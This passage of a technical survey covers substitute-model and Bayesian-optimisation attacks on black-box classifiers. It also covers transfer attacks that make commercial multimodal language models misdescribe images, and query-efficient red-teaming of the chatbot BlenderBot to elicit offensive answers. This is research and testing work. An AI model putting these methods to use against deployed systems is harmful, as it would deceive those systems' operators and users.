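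Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that it also makes a classifier a better substitute. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures this way and obtained a standard version of each. Their main comparison used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 16. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the adversarial examples, so a lower number means better transfer.

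| Substitute | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Awad and colleagues think this happens because adversarially trained models rely on object shapes, such as an ostrich's head and legs, which most classifiers also use. Standard models depend more on textures and backgrounds, and different models use different ones. However, examples made with standard substitutes often transferred well between closely related architectures. The adversarially trained models were trained only on changes of up to 2, an eighth of the size used in the test, and those used as targets classified only 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. Models trained against larger changes might resist these examples much better.

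Papernot and colleagues found that success depended similarly on the size of the changes used in training. Examples made with their substitute, again with ε = 0.3, fooled the target 38.5% of the time if it had trained on changes of 0.15, and 1.3% if it had trained on changes of 0.3. Examples made with the first target's own gradients fooled it only 10.1% of the time. Training on small changes had shrunk that target's gradients near ordinary images without moving the decision boundary far enough away, while the substitute's gradients were still useful for the attack. A gradient-based white-box test can therefore make a classifier look safer than it is, and an attack through a substitute is a useful check.

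### A guarantee and its assumptions

None of these attacks is guaranteed to succeed, but *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a version that alternates between training a substitute and attacking it must succeed within a limited number of rounds. This version builds a new substitute for each photograph. The first training set consists of the photograph and the 299 most similar images from a random sample of 10,000, all labelled by the target. In each round, the attack trains the substitute, finds an adversarial example for it and tries that example on the target. If the target isn't fooled, the attack adds the example to the training set with the target's label and looks for another. The distance between consecutive examples must shrink each time.

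The proof assumes that the substitute gives every training input the target's label with a margin (half the gap between its two highest scores) of at least m, that its scores change by at most γ per unit of change in the input, and that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. The initial perturbation limit is δ, and t, slightly below 1, is the factor by which the distance between successive examples must shrink.

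1. By round j, the latest two examples are at most t^(j−1) · δ apart.
2. Once this distance is below m/γ, the substitute's scores differ too little between the two examples for its label to change.
3. The later example fools the substitute, so the substitute must also give the earlier one a wrong label. It learned that label from the target, which means that the earlier example had already fooled the target.

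This takes about 1 + ln(δγ/m)/ln(1/t) rounds. Chistyakova and Pautov used t = 0.99, δ = 0.125 and, in most tests, 500 queries, of which 200 remained after the initial labelling. If changing the pixels by 1/255 is enough to flip the substitute's label for the original photograph, then γ/m is at least 255 and the guarantee requires about 345 rounds, more than the budget allows. The guarantee also can't show in advance that a target is vulnerable. If the target has no adversarial example within the limit, at least one assumption must fail, most likely the assumption that the substitute can be fooled in every round.

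The method succeeded on all 100 images in each of eight settings. Several label-only competitors also reached 100%, because the test accepted changes of any size. The new method's changes were smaller. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, its largest pixel change averaged 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the best competitor. Both values are four to six times the usual limit for photographs. Among score-based attacks, Square Attack succeeded on only 26% of images against a vision transformer within 500 queries. In tests by Krone and colleagues, it succeeded on about half the images within 102 queries against a similar model, so this baseline was probably weaker than it should have been.

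### Transfer to multimodal models

An attacker may not need to train a substitute if similar models are publicly available. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the substitutes were three open models that match images with text, and the targets were multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers altered each photograph so that the target would describe a different, chosen scene, without querying any target while making the changes. With an ℓ∞ limit of 16, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on average across ten commercial models, ranging from 62% for MiMo V2.5 to 86% for Grok 4.3. Halving the limit to 8 reduced the average on six of these models from 81% to 48%. Adding a fourth substitute raised the 81% average by less than one percentage point.

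These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. A language model compared the target's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen scene, and Nie and colleagues counted a similarity above 0.5 as a success. By this standard, an older method called M-Attack succeeded 29% of the time on GPT-5.4. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which M-Attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on the same model. Most of the transferred examples may therefore convey only the general idea of the chosen scene.

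Even so, they can prevent a model from recognising what is in the photograph. In tests by Nie and colleagues, the attack cut six commercial models' average accuracy on questions about the original images from 61% to 16%. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

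## Combining a substitute classifier with queries to the target

An attack that relies only on a substitute has no way to correct an adversarial example that fails against the target. A query-based attack can make corrections using the target's scores, but it starts with no information about which of a photograph's 268,203 numbers matter, and each query returns only one set of scores. A hybrid attack can use the substitute to choose a change to the picture without querying the target, then query the target to check whether the change worked. Some hybrids in the review by Suya and colleagues instead use the target's outputs to improve the substitute, for example by retraining it, so that later examples transfer better.

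### Following the substitute's gradient

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, argued that earlier hybrids trusted the substitute too little. Their own attack needs the target's scores and limits the ℓ₂ norm of the change. It starts from the original picture and works as follows:

1. Find the target's two highest-scoring classes for the current picture, and compute the gradient of the margin between these classes on the substitute.
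2. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the substitute's margin, reduce the total change if it exceeds the limit, and query the target.
3. If the target's margin falls, keep the step and return to step 1. Otherwise, try the opposite direction.
4. If that fails too, give every class a random weight between −1 and 1, and compute the gradient of the weighted sum of the substitute's class scores. Try a step each way, and draw new weights until the target's margin falls. Then return to step 1.

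The fallback in step 4 makes the search space much smaller. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 class scores, so the substitute has 1,000 gradients at any picture, one for each score. A small change at right angles to all of them has almost no effect on the substitute's output, and probably little on the target's if both networks respond to similar features. A completely random change to a photograph with 268,203 numbers has on average only 0.4% of its squared length in the space spanned by these gradients.

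Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified images per target, using up to 10,000 queries per image. If spread evenly over the image, the permitted change would alter each colour value by about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The first three columns of results are for a single substitute, a ResNet-152, and the last is for a set of four other substitutes, again without the fallback.

| Target | Median queries | Success rate | Without fallback | Four substitutes, without fallback |
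|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.25% | 80.2% |

The attack relies on the gradient for speed and the fallback for reliability. Many images needed fewer than ten queries and hardly used the fallback. On images that did need it, the fallback typically took about ten times as many queries as the gradient steps, so the median query count is a poor guide to the difficult images. In targeted attacks, more than half of the 1,000 images needed the fallback at some point, even with four substitutes.

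The four substitutes included a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34, which are closely related to two of the targets. None was closely related to Inception-v3, which may be why the fallback still mattered for that target. Some older hybrids also came much closer to these results once Lord and colleagues tuned the hybrids' settings.

They also tested whether a fixed list of directions could replace the substitute's gradient. They collected gradients at many other pictures and extracted the most common patterns. Searching along these patterns was no better than along low-frequency waves, and much worse than using the gradient at the current picture. The substitute is therefore useful mainly because it provides information specific to each picture.

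### The substitute as the mean of a Gaussian process

A gradient describes a function only near one picture, and the attack above discards the results of failed steps. A Gaussian process uses all past results, but the versions described so far start with a constant mean, which includes no prior knowledge of the target. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) replaced this constant with the substitute's loss.

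Let f(x) be the target's margin for input x and f′(x) the substitute's margin for the same input. The attacker can compute f′ anywhere without a query. The model is

f(x) = f′(x) + ε(x),

where ε is a Gaussian process with mean zero. Subtracting f′ from both sides leaves an ordinary Gaussian process for the difference between the two classifiers. The attacker observes this difference at every queried input, predicts it elsewhere with the usual formula, and adds f′ back. With **y** for the target's observed values and **y′** for the substitute's values at the same inputs, the prediction and squared standard error at a new input x\* are

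ŷ = f′(x\*) + **r**ᵀR⁻¹(**y** − **y′**) and s² = σ²(1 − **r**ᵀR⁻¹**r**).

If the substitute matches the target exactly, all the differences are zero and the prediction is right everywhere. Far from any data point, the prediction returns to the substitute's value instead of a constant. The standard error doesn't change.

The two-point example had results of 1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 2. Suppose a substitute gives 0.8, −1.0, −0.4 and 0.6 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

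1. The differences at the evaluated inputs are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and −0.5 − (−0.4) = −0.1.
2. Multiplying R⁻¹ by these differences gives the weights 0.2175 and −0.1295.
3. At x = 1, the predicted difference is 0.6065 × (0.2175 − 0.1295) = 0.053, so the prediction is −1.0 + 0.053 = −0.947.
4. At x = 3, the predicted difference is 0.0111 × 0.2175 − 0.6065 × 0.1295 = −0.076, so the prediction is 0.6 − 0.076 = 0.524.

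| | x = 1, no substitute | x = 1, with substitute | x = 3, no substitute | x = 3, with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.267 | −0.947 | −0.380 | 0.524 |
| Standard error | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Expected improvement | 0.027 | 0.524 | 0.260 | 0.037 |

The next query is now at x = 1 instead of x = 3. The model predicts a low value at x = 1 only because the substitute does, and the substitute was nearly right at the two inputs where the user could check it. If the user also refitted σ, the standard errors would be a fifth of what refitting would give without the substitute, because the differences are a fifth as large as the results.

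### How far to trust the substitute

A bad substitute can mislead this model. Cheng and colleagues showed how much with a regret bound. Restated for minimisation, their rule queries the input with the lowest value of ŷ − bs, where b = ‖f − f′‖ₖ. This norm depends on both the size and the roughness of a function, as measured by the kernel. The cumulative regret after T queries is then at most

R_T ≤ ‖f − f′‖ₖ · √(C · T · γ_T),

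where C and the maximum information gain γ_T are the same as in the bound of Srinivas and colleagues. The proof follows the same steps, with b in place of √β_t.

Without a substitute, f′ is zero and the first factor is ‖f‖ₖ. The substitute therefore improves the bound only if the difference between the classifiers has a smaller norm than the target's margin, which is hard to achieve when there are many inputs. For two linear functions of equal steepness, the cosine of the angle between their slopes must be above 0.5. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

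Cheng and colleagues therefore multiplied the substitute's loss by a weight λ. A weight of 0 ignores the substitute and a weight of 1 trusts it fully. The smallest possible norm is given by

min ‖f − λf′‖ₖ² = ‖f‖ₖ² − ⟨f, f′⟩ₖ² / ‖f′‖ₖ²,

where ⟨f, f′⟩ₖ is the inner product that belongs to the norm. This is never larger than ‖f‖ₖ², so with the ideal weight even a useless substitute does not make the bound worse. For the linear case, the table shows the first factor of the bound as a multiple of its value without a substitute.

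| Cosine between the slopes | Full weight | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Giving the substitute full weight is almost ideal when it is very similar to the target, but harmful when it is dissimilar. Even with the ideal weight, a cosine similarity of 0.2 improves the bound by only 2%.

The attacker can't compute the ideal weight, because f is unknown. Cheng and colleagues estimated the norm of the difference by that of the smoothest function that passes through the observed differences. Its square is

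(**y** − λ**y′**)ᵀ R⁻¹ (**y** − λ**y′**).

With σ² = 1, the exponent of the Gaussian process likelihood is minus half of this expression, so minimising the estimate over λ is the same as fitting λ by maximum likelihood. For a fixed kernel, the solution is

λ̂ = **y′**ᵀR⁻¹**y** / **y′**ᵀR⁻¹**y′**.

The program can fit λ together with the kernel's parameters, without extra queries. But the true difference may be much rougher than the smoothest function through a few points, so the estimate of the norm can err only on the low side, and early weights are unreliable. In the two-point example, λ̂ is 1.25 because both results happen to be exactly 1.25 times the substitute's values, but two results are too few to justify much confidence in that estimate.

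The substitute becomes a bad one if its values at the two evaluated inputs are changed to 0.5 and 1.0 while those at x = 1 and x = 3 stay the same. It is then wrong about both results and has the wrong sign at x = 2. With full weight on the substitute, the model still predicts −1.53 at x = 1, and the expected improvement there rises to 1.04, so the search chooses x = 1 even though the substitute was wrong at both evaluated inputs. Fitting the weight instead gives −0.09. Expected improvement is then 0.015 at x = 1 and 0.260 at x = 3, so the search chooses x = 3, as it did without a substitute.

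Cheng and colleagues first rescaled both sets of values to mean zero and standard deviation one, a step the example leaves out. This keeps a substitute with generally larger scores from looking worse than it is.

### What the prior adds in practice

They tested the method on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack could make up to 1,000 queries per image, see the target's scores and change each image within an ℓ∞ limit. The substitute was a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 for ImageNet. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

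| Target | Square Attack | Gaussian process, no substitute | Full weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.2% (206) | 99.6% (83) | 99.9% (16) | 100% (15) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 76.8% (194) | 89.2% (169) | 60.8% (186) | 91.4% (115) |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% (95) | 97.8% (133) | 78.7% (136) | 98.7% (95) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 71.0% (188) | 77.5% (219) | 43.9% (223) | 83.6% (189) |

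On CIFAR-10 the substitute was so similar to the target that the weight hardly mattered. The average of 15 queries includes ten initial random queries, and the median was 11, so at least half the attacks had succeeded by the first query chosen using the model.

On ImageNet, giving the substitute full weight was worse than using no substitute. If failed attacks count as 1,000 queries each, the average for Inception-v3 is about 260 queries without a substitute, 500 with full weight and 190 with the fitted weight. The fitted weights suggest the same cause as the theory. After five rounds they averaged about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, and they were lowest for ViT-B/16, a transformer and the target whose architecture differs most from the substitute's.

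The substitute's advantage on ImageNet shrank when the attack searched over low-resolution changes. On Inception-v3, the Gaussian-process attack then succeeded on 94.1% of images without a substitute and 94.4% with one, and the substitute reduced the average number of queries from 104 to 81. The substitute may help partly by steering the search towards smooth, coarse patterns, which work better than pixel noise. An attacker can also do this by searching over low-resolution changes.

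Two further comparisons show why the attack needs both the substitute's loss and the target's answers. In a low-resolution test on Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues removed the Gaussian process and repeatedly sent the target whatever looked best on the substitute. Successful attacks then took a median of two queries, but only 39.8% of attacks succeeded. In another test, on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, they gave an ordinary Gaussian-process search the location of the substitute's best adversarial example, but not the substitute's loss elsewhere. The median was 12 queries, compared with 11 for the full method, but the average was 78 instead of 15. One promising location is enough for the easy images, but when it fails, the search needs the substitute's loss elsewhere to guide it.

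A substitute can also be bad because of how it was trained. When Cheng and colleagues attacked the standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 using an adversarially trained substitute, the attack averaged 84 queries with the substitute at full weight, no better than the 83 without a substitute. Fitting the weight reduced the average to 66. They attribute the poor result at full weight to the very different loss surfaces of adversarially trained and standard models. Awad and colleagues had found that adversarially trained models make good substitutes on ImageNet, but their models were trained on much smaller perturbations, and they measured only whether finished adversarial examples transferred. A model that produces transferable examples may still predict the target's margin poorly at thousands of other inputs.

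Cheng and colleagues attacked adversarially trained targets using substitutes that were also adversarially trained, because standard substitutes are hardly any use against such targets. The table again shows success rates on CIFAR-10 and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Source of the target | Square Attack | No substitute | Full weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
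| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 13.2% (340) | 26.1% (232) | 36.2% (35) | 36.2% (27) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 15.0% (319) | 23.7% (354) | 32.2% (38) | 33.9% (31) |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 11.6% (269) | 20.4% (180) | 25.9% (22) | 27.2% (22) |

The averages overstate how much the substitute helped. For the first target, the average for successful attacks fell from 232 to 27 queries, but most attacks still failed. If each failure is counted as 1,000 queries, the averages are about 800 without the substitute and 650 with it. With the substitute, the attack succeeds quickly on the easy images and also succeeds on some where the plain search fails, but both methods fail on nearly two thirds of the images.

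Lord and colleagues reported that their attack also worked efficiently against an adversarially trained Inception-v3. This was an easier target than the three above, because the adversarial examples used to train it were all made in a single step, and its developers had acknowledged that white-box attacks using repeated steps could fool it.

### Several substitutes

An attacker with several substitutes can search for the best way to combine them. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, gave each of up to 20 substitutes a weight wᵢ and generated each query by minimising the weighted sum of their losses,

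Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(x + δ), subject to the perturbation limit.

The first query uses equal weights, which makes it an ordinary transfer attack. If it fails, the attack raises and lowers one weight, generates a new picture for each setting, queries the target with both, and keeps the better one. It then moves on to the next weight. The search has only 20 variables, the weights, instead of one for every pixel value.

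Against three ImageNet classifiers, the attack needed about three queries on average for targeted success rates above 90%, and one or two for untargeted rates above 99%. These averages are so low that many attacks must have succeeded with the equal-weight image, before the search began. The method shifts much of the computation to the attacker's own computer, because every query requires many gradient steps through all the substitutes. It also needs a diverse set of substitutes, because no choice of weights can give their combination a weakness that none of them has.

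Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, developed a hybrid for targets that return only a label. It minimises the distance to the decision boundary along a direction θ, the objective described earlier for label-only access. In each round, it improves θ as follows:

1. Locate the substitute's own boundary along θ, which requires no queries to the target, and compute the gradient of the substitute's margin there. This gradient is proportional to that of the substitute's boundary distance.
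2. Draw random directions and use one query for each to check whether it brings the target's boundary closer. Reverse those that don't, and add them all up into one combined direction.
3. Measure how quickly the target's boundary distance changes along the substitute's direction and along the combined one. Each measurement takes several queries, because it requires repeatedly halving an interval.
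4. Weight each direction by its measured slope, add them, and take a step.

Step 3 has the same purpose as the fitted λ. If the substitute's direction is useless, its measured slope is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. Ma and colleagues derived formulas for the accuracy of the estimated gradient, measured by its cosine with the true one. For a CIFAR-10 image, 200 random directions alone give a typical cosine of 0.20. Adding a substitute whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 raises this to 0.36, while replacing one random direction with a useless substitute leaves it at 0.20. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, 200 random directions give only 0.03, so adding even a poor substitute with a cosine of 0.1 more than triples the accuracy.

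The table shows the average ℓ₂ size of the change after 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The limit for a successful attack was 12.3.

| Target | No substitute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Swin Transformer | 53.4 | 39.4 | 18.0 | 13.9 | 12.1 |
| GC ViT | 35.8 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 13.0 | 10.4 |

One substitute was nearly enough for ResNet-101, a convolutional network, but the other two targets, both transformers, needed more. Similarity of architecture probably explains the difference. On another transformer, a ResNet-50 substitute reduced the average change only from 25.3 to 22.7, while adding ConViT, also a transformer, reduced it to 11.3. Against adversarially trained targets, the attack again worked best with adversarially trained substitutes, and using two worked better than using one.

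In *Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) combined Bayesian optimisation with transfer-based attacks to search a low-dimensional latent space, and reported high success rates within 1,000 queries.

### Would an attacker have a close substitute?

Most of these results depend on a target that returns all its scores and a substitute trained on the same data. One peer reviewer of *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), a paper on an earlier hybrid method, called this a huge simplification. Someone trying to evade an advertisement detector, for example, would have trouble finding any substitute for it. In benchmark tests, the substitute is usually a similar network trained on the same images, often with similar settings.

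The reviewer also doubted whether the queries contributed as much as the results suggested. The hybrid's transfer attack alone fooled a ResNet-50 on 68.6% of images, and counting each of those as one query lowers the average number of queries. The hybrid could also retrain its substitute on the target's answers, but this reduced queries by only about 14% and required the attacker to work on many images at once, such as 1,000. In reply, the authors pointed to results showing that retraining still helped. The reviewer did not consider attacking 1,000 images at once practical and kept the original score.

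The review by Suya and colleagues supports the main objection. All the hybrid attacks they found that used ready-made substitutes assumed that the attacker could see the target's complete scores and that the substitutes were trained on data very similar to the target's. They thought a realistic attacker was more likely to have plenty of loosely related images and see only the top few scores, and they found no attack designed for that combination.

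Lord and colleagues called the question controversial and took no position. They replied that researchers were already studying this setting and should know how easy attacks in it are, since one substitute reduces the number of queries to a handful. They were more interested in what the attack shows about neural networks. It relies entirely on the substitute's gradients, so it could not work unless the two networks had learned similar features. They acknowledged that publishing the method could help a real attacker if the target returned its scores and a suitable substitute existed.

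In 2022, Cai and colleagues used substitutes trained on ImageNet to attack Google's commercial image-labelling service, and reported a 91% success rate with an average of 2.9 queries. The attacks were untargeted, however, and a service with tens of thousands of labels may switch to a closely related label after a fairly small disturbance.

Similar training data do not guarantee success either. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested several attacks on a range of ImageNet classifiers, allowing only 100 queries per image. MCGAttack, a hybrid that prepares on several substitutes and then adapts to the target, succeeded on 82.6% of images against a ResNet-50. It succeeded on 49.4% against ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), 23.8% against a Swin Transformer, and 20.9% against MambaVision, which belongs to a more recent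 family called state-space models. CGAttack, an older hybrid, succeeded on 44.0% against the ResNet-50 and 13.4% against MambaVision.

Song and colleagues proposed an attack that needs no substitute. It uses a language model to suggest edits, such as a different background, different weather or a new surface colour, and an image generator to make them. It then uses the target's margin to choose which edits to keep and combine. The attack had the highest success rate on all eight targets, but it can change most of the picture, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of attacks limited to small changes.

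An attacker without a substitute can train one on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did, but the training queries add to the attack's total. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the ready-made substitute saved an average of 68 queries per image. If a trained substitute were equally good, it would make up for 800 training queries, the number used in the smallest attacks on digit classifiers, after 12 images. It would make up for 100,000 after about 1,500 images.

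People who test their own classifier can avoid this problem by training a close substitute on the classifier's training data. The result shows what a well-informed outsider could do. To estimate what a less informed outsider could do, they can repeat the test with a substitute that has a different architecture and was trained on other data.

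## Probing text classifiers, language models and simulated systems

The attacks described so far start from one picture and stop at the first wrong label. Someone responsible for a chatbot or an aircraft's camera system usually also wants to know which kinds of input make it fail and how often it will fail in normal use. A statistical surrogate can help with all of this, but the acquisition function has to suit the aim.

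### Why a search overstates the failure rate

Suppose 99% of the prompts a chatbot receives are ordinary, and the chatbot fails on 0.1% of them. The other 1% are unusual, and it fails on 30% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.4%. A tester who wants a single failure should send only unusual prompts, and will need about three on average. A tester who wants many different failures should also send some ordinary prompts, because failures there may have other causes.

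A search for failures with a budget of 1,000 queries might send 900 unusual prompts and 100 ordinary ones. It would find about 270 failures, a rate of 27%, which is nearly 70 times the true rate. Importance sampling, an old statistical method, corrects for this by weighting each result:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of an input in normal use, and q is the probability that the search selects it. The weight is 0.01/0.9 = 0.011 for an unusual prompt and 0.99/0.1 = 9.9 for an ordinary one. The 270 unusual failures add 0.3 percentage points to the estimate in total, while each ordinary failure adds about 1 point. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, as the table shows. It is around 0.3% in about 90% of such tests, when no ordinary prompt fails, and around 1.3% in most of the others.

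| Unusual prompts | Ordinary prompts | Expected failures | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 270 | 0.31 points |
| About 10 (random selection) | About 990 | 4 | 0.20 points |
| 128 | 872 | 39 | 0.11 points |

The last row is the best possible allocation for estimating the failure rate. It sends most of the queries to prompts that rarely fail, because they are so common in normal use. A search for failures sends most of its queries to prompts that are more likely to fail, and even after reweighting it estimates the rate less precisely than random selection.

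### A runway detector in a flight simulator

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects the runway in camera images, for use in an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated the images. The search varied only the angle of approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and a failure meant that the network missed the runway. Moss and colleagues also had to specify how likely each approach is in normal operation, and they assumed that most angles are close to 3 degrees.

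Each run returned only "failure" or "no failure". Such an indicator is too flat for attacks on a single picture, but it works here because failures are common among unusual approaches. In a test function that Moss and colleagues designed to resemble the detector, about a third of evenly spread points failed. They fitted a Gaussian process to the log-odds of failure, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1, and used it to choose three points per round:

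- the point with the largest standard error
- a point on the edge of a failure region, where the predicted probability of failure is close to 50%
- a random point from the predicted failure regions, drawn in proportion to its probability in normal operation

The first two rules also favour likely approaches, but less and less as the search continues.

After 333 rounds, 571 of the 999 runs (57%) had failed. The estimated failure rate in normal operation was 0.58%, so 999 runs with randomly drawn approaches would have produced about six failures.

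Moss and colleagues used the final surrogate to classify 250,000 grid points and added up the probabilities of those it predicted to fail, instead of reweighting the runs themselves. This avoids the noise in the chatbot example, but if the search never enters a failure region, the surrogate may classify it as safe. The detector's true failure rate is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known rates, the method's error was below 1% of the true value after 999 evaluations. Space-filling designs with the same surrogate were off by 17% to 58% on two of these problems, though two of the designs came within 1% on the third.

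A further test used an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 evaluations. It shows how differently the three rules behave.

| Rule | Evaluations that failed | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest standard error | 4% | 4.4% |
| Edge of a failure region | 41% | 93.7% |
| Predicted failure regions | 71% | 21.7% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The rule that found the most failures gave a poor estimate of the failure rate. Pure exploration found the fewest, but its estimate was almost as accurate as that of all three rules together. The edge rule probably traced one region and missed the other. Moss and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate for the aircraft also depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches, and recommended learning that distribution from flight data.

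### Surrogates for words and proteins

Angles and distances are continuous, but a text is a sequence of words. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, attacked text classifiers by replacing words with near-synonyms. Each position in the text becomes a categorical variable whose values are the original word and its permitted replacements. The attack sees the classifier's scores and lowers the margin. The correlation between two versions s and s′ of a text is

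k(s, s′) = exp(−Σᵢ 1/βᵢ), with the sum over the positions i where they differ.

Each position has its own length scale βᵢ, which the program fits to the results. If βᵢ is 10, replacing the word leaves the correlation at 0.90, so the position hardly matters. If βᵢ is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.14. The search therefore learns which words matter as it runs. Most earlier attacks rank the words once at the start and then change each word at most once. For a text of 20 words with five options each, such an attack can choose from only 81 of the 95 trillion possible versions.

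Like a simple count of mismatches, this kernel can't account for two replacements having nearly the same meaning. Long texts also have too many positions for one Gaussian process, so Lee and colleagues split each text into blocks and optimised one block at a time, starting with the most important. Their program first measures a block's importance by deleting the block, and later by adding up 1/βᵢ over its positions. It fits the model only to a varied selection of the results for the current block, which limits the fitting time however many queries the attack makes.

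The table compares the attack with earlier ones that used the same lists of replacements. It gives success rates and the average number of queries, which this time counts failed attacks too.

| Classifier's task | Earlier attack | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 57.1% (367) | 77.4% (217) |
| Short film reviews | 89.2% (115) | 95.7% (67) |
| Long film reviews | 97.6% (1,672) | 99.6% (449) |
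| Long film reviews, other replacements | 100% (113,343) | 100% (352) |
| Enzyme or not, from a protein sequence | 83.8% (619) | 99.8% (285) |

The very large figure in the fourth row is for an evolutionary method, while the other earlier attacks use a fixed ranking of words. On the news texts where both attacks fooled the classifier, Bayesian optimisation needed 154 queries and the earlier attack needed 311, so its advantage does not come only from the difficult texts.

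Some of the attack's successes may not be real errors. In one restaurant review, it changed "exceptionally clean" to "exceptionally unpolluted", which keeps the meaning but is a phrase few people would write. For proteins, the permitted replacements are based on measurements of how much exchanging one amino acid for another affects a protein's activity on average. A particular exchange could still change what the protein does, in which case the classifier's new answer might be correct.

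### Red-teaming a chatbot

Red-teaming means looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. A chatbot's answers have no correct class and therefore no margin, so an automatic judge, usually another trained model, has to score them. Two of the same researchers later worked with others on *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which started with a large pool of possible inputs taken from collections of dialogues or written by a language model. A classifier of offensive language scored each answer between −1 and 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure.

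Their Gaussian process predicts the judge's score from an embedding of the input, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The aim is many different failures, so the objective also penalises repetition. Restated for minimisation, it is

λ · B(u) − R(u),

where R(u) is the judge's score for the answer to input u, and B(u) measures how much wording u and the failures found so far have in common. The program can compute B exactly, so this term shifts the prediction without changing the standard error. It adjusts λ during the search to keep the failures varied.

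The acquisition function is a modified form of expected improvement. The ordinary version would soon favour only inputs likely to produce a more offensive answer than the worst so far. Lee and colleagues counted every failure as a score of 0 when they calculated the best value so far, so inputs predicted to cause mild failures remain worth testing.

The tests used BlenderBot, an older open chatbot, with 20,000 queries for each pool. The table shows the percentage of queries that the judge counted as failures. The results in the third and fourth columns also use the judge's score for the input text, which requires no queries to the chatbot.

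| Pool | Random selection | Bayesian optimisation | Most offensive inputs | Bayesian optimisation with input scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Written by the model OPT | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| Everyday conversations | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Conversations about emotions | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Attempts to provoke chatbots | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |

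Bayesian optimisation found between 2 and 13 times as many failures as random selection, and these were slightly more varied. But random selection is easy to beat. Sending the most offensive inputs worked better than the basic Bayesian search on three of the five pools. With input scores added, the Bayesian search clearly beat this simple rule on the first two pools but had almost no lead on the others. It may be more useful for finding harmless-looking inputs that cause offensive answers. After the researchers removed all offensive inputs from the Bloom pool, 6.4% of the inputs chosen by the Bayesian search caused offensive answers, compared with 3.1% for the simple rule and 0.6% for random selection.

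### When the judge is wrong

A search guided only by the judge's score favours inputs that the judge wrongly flags as well as those on which the chatbot fails. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of a pool of one million inputs, and the judge flags 90% of the failures and 2% of the harmless answers. The pool then contains 9,000 failures that the judge would flag and 19,800 false alarms, almost enough to use up a budget of 20,000 queries. If the false alarms have something in common, such as medical vocabulary, the surrogate will learn to predict them.

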